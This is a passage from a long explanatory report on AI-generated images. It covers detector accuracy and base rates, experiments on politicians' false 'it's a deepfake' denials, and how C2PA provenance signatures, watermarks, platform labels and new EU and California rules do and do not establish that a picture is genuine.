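*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and more realistic test. It compared 24 systems on 600 generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, most of them found through news stories, fact-checks and social media posts, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Average balanced accuracy was 58 per cent for detectors that work only on the image, 60 per cent for AI models specialised in forensics, and 73 per cent for general-purpose AI models. One of the systems, B-Free, had averaged 87 per cent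 on eight older benchmarks but scored 67 per cent on this one.

The table gives the rates for five of the systems, and what each verdict is worth as evidence.

| System | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | "Generated" multiplies the odds of a fake by | "Real" divides the odds of a fake by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGC (image detector) | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| B-Free (image detector) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 | 1.5 |
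| FakeVLM (forensic model) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general-purpose) | 40.5% | 1.7% | 24 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general-purpose) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 2.5 |

Several detectors provide good evidence when they label a picture generated, but none provides much when it labels a picture real. They are therefore little help to the passer-by who needs to show that a photograph of the van is genuine.

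The general-purpose models get part of their lead from background knowledge and material surrounding the image. One of them rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived. When Yu and colleagues cropped out captions, watermarks and other surrounding material, GPT-5.6 Sol's hit rate on the affected pictures fell from 62 to 34 per cent. Knowledge of famous events won't help with pictures of scenes that no newspaper has covered, such as a van outside a bakery.

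Small edits were even harder to detect. In one example, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, and the edited picture served as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both pictures. An edited photograph consists mostly of genuine pixels, so a detector has little to find, although the few changed pixels may be the only ones in dispute.

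Even these results may overstate the models' accuracy. The collection includes a fake only if a source documented how somebody made it, so fakes that nobody has exposed are missing. Some of the pictures, and the articles debunking them, may also have been in the models' training data.

### Ten thousand files

Suppose that a detector is much better than any of these, with a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A newsroom runs it on 10,000 files from the public, of which 1 per cent are fake. The detector flags 95 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 genuine files, which is 495. Of the 590 flagged files, only 95 are fake:

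95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

Although the detector classifies 95 per cent of all files correctly, an editor who rejected every file it flagged would discard about five genuine recordings for every fake.

A flagged file is more likely to be fake where fakes are common. If 40 per cent of the files are fake, as in the earlier example of clips offered in court, the same detector flags 3,800 fakes and 300 genuine files, so a flagged file is fake 93 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 19 in both cases, but it multiplies very different starting odds. A company that advertises its detector as 95 per cent accurate therefore can't tell a buyer how likely a flagged file is to be fake without knowing where the file came from.

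At the rates Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newsroom would flag 60 fakes and about 155 genuine files, and miss 40 fakes.

### What a newsroom can do with a score

A newsroom can use a detector to decide which files to check first. In the example, examining 590 files takes far less work than examining 10,000, and an editor can ask the sender of a flagged file for the original, compare it with other footage, or phone someone on the street. False alarms take up staff time, but the newsroom doesn't lose a genuine recording unless the editor treats the flag as proof that the file is generated.

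Only five of the 9,410 files that the detector passes are fake, mostly because there were few fakes to begin with. That average also doesn't apply to a sensational clip that somebody had a strong motive to fake. Wu and colleagues stress that evidence about how a file originated does not establish that the event in it happened. Even a perfect detector would pass the film student's staged accident and an old photograph with a false caption.

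Sometimes it is better to check the event than the picture. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, an account posted a generated picture showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail halted trains until it could inspect the bridge, which delayed 32 services. This was sensible because running a train over a broken bridge would be far worse than a delay, and a detector that wrongly dismissed even one real warning in twenty would not be reliable enough to justify the risk.

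### What a court can do with a score

In the doorbell case, the judge put the chance that the clip was genuine at 27 per cent after hearing the delivery company's evidence. If the cyclist's lawyer ran the clip through a video detector with B-Free's error rates and the detector labelled it "real", the odds that it was genuine would be multiplied by about 1.5, no more than they were by the householder's lukewarm testimony. The probability would rise to 36 per cent. If the detector had Gemini 3.8 Flash's error rates instead, the same result would raise the probability from 27 to 48 per cent, still just short of what the draft Rule 901(c) requires. The matching upload from the doorbell's manufacturer was much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20.

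A "generated" verdict would help the company more. If the judge starts with a 60 per cent chance that the clip is genuine and B-Free's ratio of 12 applies, that chance drops to about 11 per cent. The verdict alone might be enough for the opponent's first showing under the draft rule.

But a party can keep trying detectors until one gives the answer it wants. If ten detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and make independent errors, the chance that at least one flags a genuine clip is

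1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Real detectors share some of their errors, which lowers the figure, but a judge should still ask which tools the party ran and what each one reported. She also needs error rates for the kind of file in evidence, because the figures above come from still pictures and a detector may do much worse on dark, heavily compressed doorbell video.

An AI model's explanation for judging a picture to be generated is weaker evidence than it appears. Kim and colleagues found that models cited over-smooth skin both when they correctly identified a generated face and when they mistook a real one for generated, so the explanation added little to the verdict. A juror who hears such an explanation from an expert may take it for an independent observation.

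Wang, Cerrone and Sevier recommend that courts routinely consider technical screening, along with the file's origin, its chain of custody and expert help, but treat no single tool as decisive. They would also require the proponent to prove authenticity once the opponent gives a specific reason to suspect AI generation or material alteration. That rule would cover the shopfront with the missing vehicles only if someone had another reason to suspect it, because none of the 24 systems would have flagged it.

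## Whether people now dismiss genuine recordings

A false claim that a recording was generated is hard to refute, because no detector can reliably show that a recording is genuine. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes the liar's dividend, the benefit a liar can gain by denying that a genuine recording is real. An accused person could instead produce altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation, but someone might expose it. Calling the genuine footage fake is safer because it requires no forgery.

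Chesney and Citron expected the liar's dividend to grow with public awareness. Few people will accept that a clip is a deepfake if they have never heard of deepfakes, so teaching the public about fakes also makes false denials more plausible. They added that people tend to accept facts that suit them, and that knowing about deepfakes may give them a "convenient excuse" to reject genuine recordings they dislike.

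### Persuasion, pretext and general doubt

Suppose the driver of the red van was standing for the town council, and the passer-by also filmed him shouting at the injured cyclist. He says the video is generated. Some residents may now believe he never shouted. Some of his supporters may be sure he did, but welcome an excuse to give their neighbours for voting for him. Other residents, who have read a lot about fakes, may trust all videos a little less, including next week's footage of a flood.

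Writers often call all of this the liar's dividend, but each effect would look different in an experiment.

| Effect | Belief that the filmed event happened | Support for the person filmed | Belief in unrelated genuine recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The denial persuades | Falls after the denial | Rises among people who changed their minds | Unchanged |
| The denial gives supporters a pretext | Unchanged | Rises, mainly among supporters | Unchanged |
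| General doubt | Low even without a denial | Depends on the person | Low |

It is hard to tell from a survey whether people really doubt a genuine video, because a loyal supporter may claim to doubt one that he privately believes. Paying participants for correct answers would give them a reason to be candid.

### Denials tested on 15,287 Americans

In the largest test, *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing, usually about race, ethnicity or gender. The politicians were Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin, according to *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*. None was in office or running for office, so the experiments were unlikely to affect a real election.

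Participants then read either a response that the researchers had written for the politician or no response. One denial appealed to uncertainty. Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* quotes it as saying "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other denial blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to see through them. Participants rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and give money to the politician. They also said whether they believed the story and whether they trusted the media.

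In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. The table shows the change in support compared with a politician who said nothing, measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely participants' answers varied). Political psychologists call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Experiment | Evidence of the scandal | Denial appealing to uncertainty | Denial blaming opponents |
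|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No significant change | No significant change |
| November 2022 | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No significant change | +0.14 |

Denial worked against a written report. In 2021 it reduced the share of participants who said they would not support the politician, from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent.

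Some of this was persuasion. Three of the experiments found no significant change in belief, but their questions left it unclear whether "the story" meant the scandal or the denial. In a later experiment, researchers asked whether the politician had really made the remark, and the share who believed so fell from 44 per cent without a denial to about 35 per cent with one. When the denial blamed opponents, attitudes towards the politician improved by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party. People from the opposing party have no use for a pretext, so they were probably either persuaded or impressed that the politician had fought back.

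It is less clear that the claim of fakery mattered. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a flat denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty did better than the apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly better than the flat denial. Much of the dividend may therefore be what politicians have always gained from flat denials. Alternatively, flat denials may also work better now that people know about fakes, but the researchers could not test this.

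### Why the video result is uncertain

These experiments leave open the possibility that denials work against video. In 2022, one of the two denials did, about as well as it worked against text. In 2021, each video group had only about 420 people, too few to reliably detect a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation.

By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction. The midterm elections had also just taken place, so party feeling may have been stronger, and the researchers had recruited through a different company, whose participants paid much closer attention. Only the denial that rallied supporters worked, and the study found no significant fall in belief. The denial seems to have given people a pretext more than it persuaded them, though the study used the ambiguous question about belief.

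Another finding counts against the prediction about awareness. The *Supporting Material* reports that, among people from the opposing party, the denial that blamed opponents worked better on those who knew less about deepfakes. That result concerns scandals described in writing, so it doesn't settle whether people who know about fakes are more willing to reject a genuine video.

### A later experiment with genuine video

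All these data predate the wide use of image generators. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer experiment, from early 2024. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Half saw Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and half saw Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked them to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement calling the clip a deepfake.

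The denial raised ratings of the politician's leadership by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, a very large effect. It also made participants about 0.9 points more suspicious that someone had manipulated the clip. Party loyalty can't explain much of this, because few of the participants are likely to have cared who governs Texas or Connecticut.

But Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the experiment shows that denying works better than apologising, even against video, but not that it works better than saying nothing. A politician who apologises for being drunk admits it, which would lower people's opinion of his leadership. The researchers estimated that only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings came from people believing the clip was fake. The apology also confirms that the clip is real, so part of the difference in suspicion may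 come from the apology reducing doubt rather than the denial creating it.

People were unsure about the genuine video to begin with. Those who had seen Phelan's clip and read his apology, in which he apparently admitted to what it showed, still averaged 4.09 on the manipulation scale, where 4 meant "undecided". Slurred speech may be a special case, since slowing down ordinary footage is a well-known way to make a speaker sound drunk.

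Neither group of researchers tested a public used to the generators of 2026.

### Doubt about genuine pictures in general

Participants tested by Tan and colleagues often rejected genuine photographs, but they were looking for fakes, which news readers usually don't do. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary reading in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*. They gave 2,870 British adults the same news article, illustrated with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image, and afterwards asked where the picture had come from.

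Many people who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic. This belief was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in both demand for the outlet's newsletter and ratings of its quality. The picture's actual origin made little difference to average demand. A newspaper that pays for a photographer may therefore lose readers who assume it used a generator. However, the belief may not have caused the drop. Adena and colleagues assigned the pictures at random but could not assign beliefs about them, and readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it.

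Warnings can also reduce the weight people give to a video without changing what they say about its authenticity. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently admitting guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make participants more likely to call the video fake, but it did make them think the person less guilty. Because the warning was not about the particular video, it would presumably have weakened a genuine confession too. Surveys that measure only whether people think a video is fake may therefore miss some of the general doubt.

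Labels on generated pictures can also make people doubt the wrong claims. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated pictures. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures, and more willing to accept false claims with human-made pictures. Participants seem to have treated the labels as showing whether a claim was true, though they only showed whether its picture was generated.

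There is less evidence that a single false denial spreads doubt to other recordings. Grohmann and colleagues did not find that a claim of fakery significantly lowered trust in the media, and Schiff and colleagues found significantly lower trust only when they compared the claim with an apology. The apology may have raised trust by confirming what reporters said. One denial in one survey is a weak test of Rini's prediction that trust will decay slowly over many public disputes.

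### Denials outside the laboratory

Public figures were calling genuine recordings fake before generators could make convincing ones. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. The same year Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered questions about pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photographs that dated back to 2012, though even if he had, that was no reason to doubt the other pictures.

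Tesla made a similar argument in court in 2023, as Vlachakis (2026) recounts in the Greek article *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"). The lawsuit was over a fatal crash in which the car's self-driving feature was on. The evidence included a video of statements Elon Musk had made at a conference in 2016, which had been on YouTube for years. Tesla's lawyers argued that the statements might be deepfakes, because Musk is famous and therefore a frequent target.

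Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, so no jury considered the recordings.

The lawyers' argument would have applied to every recording of every famous person, and they ignored the film's age and the audience at the conference. Tesla risked nothing by making the argument until the judge asked for sworn testimony, because a witness who falsely denies his own words can be prosecuted. A politician who makes the same claim to reporters does not run that risk.

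During the war with Iran in 2026, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Some viewers thought genuine footage of him at a press conference was fake because a trick of the light on his palm looked like a sixth finger, a mistake typical of early image generators. A few days later he posted a video from a café and held up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers.

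According to Vlachakis, the video was genuine, but many people said it was AI-generated. Some asked why his cup was still full after a large sip, and others compared his ears with those in older photographs. Detection tools gave conflicting results. One gave a 96.9 per cent probability that the video was AI-generated, and xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly labelled it AI-generated in replies to users. The video could not end the rumour by itself because people who believed it already thought that someone was generating videos of him.

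Wrong results from AI-image detectors make doubts about real photographs look scientific. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) warns that anyone can use such a result from a public detector to discredit a real photograph. It describes a wartime photograph of a burnt corpse that people had called AI-generated, and a second version that showed a dog. Adversa, a forensic company, found that the photograph of the corpse was real and the picture of the dog was altered.

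Such cases can't show how often false denials succeed, because we only know a denial was false if somebody established that the recording was genuine. If a liar convinces everyone, the genuine recording is listed as a fake.

### How much doubt is reasonable

Some doubt about a clip of unknown origin is simply correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a genuine-looking recording is fake, given what a viewer can check. Leaving out the model's term for signed files, the probability that a recording is genuine once a detector has passed it is

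(1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of such recordings that are fake, f is the detector's false-alarm rate and s is its hit rate. With the error rates Yu and colleagues measured for the detector B-Free, a viewer should put the chance of a fake at about 7 per cent if one recording in ten is fake, and at about 30 per cent if four in ten are. A person who doubts the candidate's video to that extent is reasoning correctly, even though the video is genuine.

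A denial should raise that figure only if innocent people are more likely to deny than guilty ones. Suppose that everyone who appears in a fake denies it, and that half of the people caught in genuine recordings do too. A denial then doubles the odds of a fake, which raises the figure from 7 per cent to about 13. If nine in ten of the guilty deny, the figure stays below 8 per cent. As denials become more effective, more guilty people will use them, which makes any denial weaker evidence of a fake. A denial is stronger evidence if it contains something checkable, such as the candidate's claim that he was in another town at the time.

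People make a mistake when they doubt a recording and ignore other evidence. Diamantis and colleagues mention Donald Trump's false claim in 2024 that photographs of the huge crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. Rallies are especially easy to corroborate because reporters and thousands of people with phones attend them. Someone who had seen only one photograph from an unknown account could reasonably have wondered about it, but to keep doubting the crowd after seeing other people's footage, they would have had to believe that all of those people were lying.

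Doubting a recording because of whom it hurts is also a mistake. The candidate's supporters can check for this by asking whether they would believe the same video if it showed his rival. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, denials that blamed opponents helped a politician more among members of his or her own party than among the other side. But the difference was not statistically significant among attentive participants, and the denials also swayed the other side considerably. Political preference seems to explain only a modest part of why denials work, at least for written scandals.

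## Whether provenance records can restore trust

A detector's "real" label is weak evidence that a recording is genuine. Supporters of provenance records want cameras and editing programs to supply better evidence. A provenance record documents where a file came from and how it was changed, often with a cryptographic signature. If the passer-by's phone attached one to her photograph of the van, she could show where the picture came from without anyone searching it for signs of generation.

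The main argument for signed provenance records is that a forger can't defeat them by making a better picture. A better picture can beat a detector, and generators keep improving, but the software that checks a signature ignores what the picture shows. To forge a signature, someone needs a secret key locked inside a camera, or a flaw in the camera that holds it. Nobody can recall a generator that thousands of people have downloaded, but a manufacturer can repair a flaw in its camera.

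Suppose, for illustration, that one genuine picture in five reaches an insurer with a valid camera signature, and that one fake in a thousand does. A valid signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, so it divides the odds of a fake by 200. A "real" verdict from the best detector in the earlier table divided them by only 2.5. If the insurer's clerk starts with a 60 per cent chance that a picture is genuine, a valid signature raises it to 99.7 per cent. This result depends on keeping signed fakes very rare.

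### How a signed record works

The leading standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA describes the process in an explainer for general readers.

When the passer-by presses the shutter on a phone that supports the standard, the phone's software writes short statements about the file, called assertions. One may give the time, and another may record that a camera captured the picture. The software also computes a hash of the picture, a number of fixed length that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. With x for the picture and H for the hash function, it stores

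h = H(x)

as one more assertion. Finding a second picture with the same hash is practically impossible. The software then lists the hashes of all the assertions in a document called the claim, c, and signs the claim with a private key k, a secret number kept in the phone:

s = Sign(k, c)

The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up the Content Credential, which is normally stored inside the file. An accompanying certificate links the signature to the company or program that produced it. Websites are secured with the same type of certificate (C2PA, 2025). A certificate authority confirms who the signer is, and a higher authority may confirm the identity of that certificate authority. This chain of authorities has to end with one on a published trust list.

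A viewer's software recomputes the hash of the picture on the screen and compares it with h. It uses a public key, which matches the private one but doesn't reveal it, to check that s is the signature on c. Then it follows the certificates to the trust list. It should also check that nobody has revoked the certificate, meaning declared it invalid before its expiry date. If the record includes a timestamp from a trusted service, the software can confirm years later that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

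### One photograph from the street to the newspaper

Suppose the passer-by sends her signed photograph to the local newspaper. The picture editor opens it in a program that supports the standard, and the program checks the phone's record and finds it valid. The editor then crops out an onlooker at the left edge.

The cropped picture has different pixels, so the phone's hash no longer matches it, and the program writes a new record. This record contains an assertion about the crop, lists the original photograph as an ingredient, and includes the phone's record with a note that it was valid when the program received it. The program signs the new record with its own certificate. The newspaper's publishing system can add a further record when the picture goes online. A reader who opens the credential sees the entries for the phone, the crop and the newspaper in order.

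The reader's software can check only the newest hash against the picture on the page. The original pixels are usually not in the published file, so the reader cannot compare them with the phone's hash and relies on the editing program's note that they matched.

The history can also have gaps even when the published picture has a valid signature. If the editor crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the record won't mention the crop. If someone then opens the cropped file in a supporting program and signs it, the new signer "implicitly attests to the crop action", according to C2PA.

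Removing the record altogether is easy. A screenshot leaves it behind, and many websites discard it when they process an upload.

### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID makes changes too small to see in the pixels of a generated picture, forming a pattern that Google's detector can recognise. Wu and colleagues report that Google uses SynthID in its Nano Banana generators and that OpenAI adds it to its pictures alongside a signed record.

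The watermark holds much less information than a Content Credential. It can show that a participating company's generator made a picture, but it doesn't list later edits, and checking it requires a compatible detector. Finding a watermark can still settle a dispute. In July 2026 journalists used Google's detector to help debunk a supposed photograph of a US senator in hospital. A missing watermark proves little, because the picture may be a photograph, come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or have lost its watermark. Wu and colleagues cite research in which a program stripped watermarks from generated pictures.

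Watermarks of this kind therefore help to catch fakes made with cooperative companies' tools, but do not directly help the passer-by with a genuine photograph. Under C2PA, a watermark can also help her by acting as a reference number for a copy of the signed record in online storage, so that software can recover the record after a website has removed it from the file.

### What a valid signature shows

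If every check succeeds, a viewer knows that the picture has not changed since it was signed. The viewer also knows which assertions the signer attached, and that the signer held a key that belongs to a device or program on a trust list. C2PA warns that none of this shows whether the assertions are true.

The film student's phone would therefore sign her staged accident, since light from a real van and a real bent bicycle reached its sensor. A camera pointed at a printed picture would also produce a correct signature, because the print was in front of the lens. In Abell's terms, a reliable capture record helps establish a photograph's external object, the thing that caused the marks, but it cannot show whether that object is what the photograph appears to depict.

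A signature also cannot show whether a caption is true. Someone can post the signed photograph of the van with a false caption saying that the driver fled. Even if the caption is among the signed assertions, the signature shows only who signed it and that nobody has reworded it since.

A signature also protects whatever the phone's software did before signing. If a network had already replaced the smear on the van's number plate with a crisp 8, the hash would cover the 8 too. The record helps only if it lists which details the phone filled in.

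Generated pictures can have valid credentials, because the companies that make generators sign their output. The digital source field in these credentials identifies AI as the maker, but a viewer who sees that a generated picture has credentials and doesn't open them could mistake it for a verified photograph.

### A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

In August 2025 Nikon introduced an authenticity service for its Z6III camera, based on the C2PA standard and mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Eight days after releasing the software, Nikon confirmed a fault in it. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera could sign pictures it had not captured. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner,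 and verification software accepted the signature.

Nikon suspended its image authenticity service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, Digital Camera World reported in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The company told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures, including those on genuine photographs, "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

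The revocation did not take full effect, because checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. The pug image kept passing the default check. When Horshack turned on the extra check, his signed fakes failed, and he asked the developers of one widely available tool to make that check the default. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

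In the insurer's example, if a similar flaw let one fake in fifty carry a valid signature instead of one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio would fall from 200 to 10. The damage need not spread to every signed picture, because a certificate identifies its maker, and a clerk can discount one company's signatures while still accepting another's. But the clerk can do this only after somebody finds the flaw and reports it. Horshack did both quickly, whereas a forger would have kept quiet.

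### Cameras that sign and platforms that discard the record

Secure capture, in which a camera signs a picture as it takes it, is still mostly a professional feature. Canon (2026) announced in May that it would begin supplying news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa with a system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history. The system works with two high-end cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II. Some phones also sign pictures, including Google's Pixel 10, which has had Content Credentials built into its camera app since 2025, but a passer-by may be using one of the many phones that lack them.

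Signing a picture helps only if the record reaches viewers intact. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested what four social media platforms do with the signals that generators attach. On 21 September they used ten popular tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. The researchers posted the files from empty accounts and checked for AI labels a day later.

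The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 and X 7 of 17. All four labelled everything from Google's Gemini. X labelled nothing from Adobe, although Adobe's files carried valid Content Credentials. Instagram and YouTube put some labels in the post's description, where a viewer needs one or two clicks to find them.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. This is good evidence that a signal in the pixels survives better than a record attached to the file. Only TikTok consistently added signals about its own labels to the downloaded files.

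The test used one prompt and at most one picture and one video from each tool, so the exact percentages mean little. It also measured labels on generated files and did not test signed photographs from a camera. But a camera's Content Credential has the same format as the ones that disappeared, so the platforms' processing probably removes it too. A few platforms do display positive records. LinkedIn shows Content Credentials where they are available, and YouTube can add the words "Captured with a camera" to a video's description, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI labels.

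In a separate sample of public posts about subjects such as wars, floods and elections, platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts identified. Seeing labels on some fakes may affect how users judge posts without labels.

### How people read labels and missing labels

Researchers worry that when people see labels on some generated pictures, they will assume that unlabeled pictures are genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with news photographs and six with generated or AI-altered pictures, and rated whether the event shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label.

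In one experiment, labelling a picture lowered its rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels also raised ratings of unlabelled pictures by about 0.02. The rise was 0.024 for genuine photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was not. If that pattern is real, much of the side effect is welcome, because people should believe genuine photographs. But the difference between the two rises was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish whether missing labels make fakes more convincing. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people in all, also found that labelling only some content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic.

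People also use AI labels to judge whether a post's claim is true, which the labels don't cover. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts each and asked whether the claims in them were true. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 85 per cent of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82 per cent when they weren't. But, as described earlier, labels made them worse at judging true claims with AI pictures and false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The labels didn't reassure them much either, as two-thirds of those who saw only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures.

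More detailed records might prevent some of these mistakes. LeeYouk and Karahalios built an experimental feed in which creators describe how they used AI, attach their source pictures and mark the altered regions. Fifteen viewers each looked at nine posts about the war with Iran. In 26 of the 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture's authenticity, and ten of the fifteen viewers gave at least one such rating. This is a sensible way to read a provenance record, because an honest account of how someone made a picture of an air strike doesn't show that the air strike happened.

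The experiment's results for creators were less encouraging. Fifteen creators each filled in records for three pictures, using information the researchers had given them. One creator chose "audio cleanup" to describe the changes to all three still images. For a picture of a radar installation, the researchers supplied no source material, but nine creators attached a source picture anyway, and three attached links to chats about other pictures. A cryptographic signature would have preserved these errors, not corrected them.

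The study had too few people and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether detailed records improve judgement. The viewers were also told to explore the records, while people scrolling through an ordinary feed may never open one.

Marking genuine pictures might keep viewers from trusting other pictures merely because they lack an AI label. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warnings on some false news headlines made the unmarked ones more believable. Adding a "verified" mark to true headlines eliminated that effect. A visible mark on camera-signed photographs might work similarly, though viewers could overrate it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention a study in which people who saw C2PA-style indicators confused the indicator's credibility with the picture's.

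### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in machine-readable form, through attached data, watermarks or similar signals. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. Generators already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

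The European Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June and guidelines on 20 July. The code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 are binding. Under the guidelines, cropping and colour adjustment are standard edits that need no disclosure, while removing or inserting an object is manipulation. Erasing two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront would therefore count as manipulation.

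The disclosure duty does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could exempt many of the social media users who post deepfakes. A fraudulent insurance claimant probably couldn't use this exemption, but someone willing to commit fraud is unlikely to add a label. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures the largest platforms can take against serious risks to society, but does not require it.

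California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers of generators to put hidden disclosures in generated pictures, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and extended the law to three other groups. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must let users see the provenance data in the files they distribute and must not knowingly remove it, as far as technically feasible. From the same date, websites that offer generators for download must not knowingly offer one that omits the required disclosures. For new camera and phone models produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, manufacturers must let users record a picture's origin and must turn this option on by default where feasible.

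The European duties are mainly meant to identify generated pictures, whereas the amended California law also helps people show that a photograph came from a camera. Its rule for platforms addresses the losses that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured. But if most new phones start signing photographs, viewers will have more reason to doubt pictures from phones that don't.

### Witnesses without a signature

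In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. It says it does not intend the standard to create a two-tier system in which unsigned files are always less trusted. But a missing signature should count more against a picture when a larger share of genuine pictures are signed.

In the insurer's example, 80 per cent of genuine pictures and 99.9 per cent of fakes arrive unsigned, so a missing signature lowers the chance that a picture is genuine only from 60 per cent to about 55. If signing phones became common, 95 per cent of genuine pictures might arrive with a valid signature, while signed fakes stayed as rare as before. A missing signature would then lower the chance from 60 per cent to 7. A passer-by with an old phone would have a much harder time convincing the insurer, even though her photograph would be no worse.

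The clerk can avoid some of this unfairness by comparing the picture only with others from similar devices. If she knows it came from a six-year-old phone, the missing signature again means little, because few phones of that age sign anything. But a forger can also say that a picture came from an old phone. She can ask to see the phone, though not when the upload is anonymous.

The first people to get signing cameras are often those who need them least. Canon's system is for news organisations, whose photographers already have an employer to vouch for them. Someone who films police violence on a cheap phone and posts it through a service that strips provenance records has no employer to vouch for the footage and no record for viewers to check.

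Provenance records can also help identify anonymous witnesses. A Content Credential does not have to name anyone, but it may include a time and a place, and if a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, an investigator can link one anonymous photograph to others from that camera. *Identity Assertion* describes an optional extension that lets a named person or organisation sign statements about their connection to a file. This helps newspapers that want credit for their pictures, but it is dangerous for a witness whose government wants to know who was filming. If editors and courts start to expect these signatures, witnesses will find it hard to refuse, even though signing is optional.

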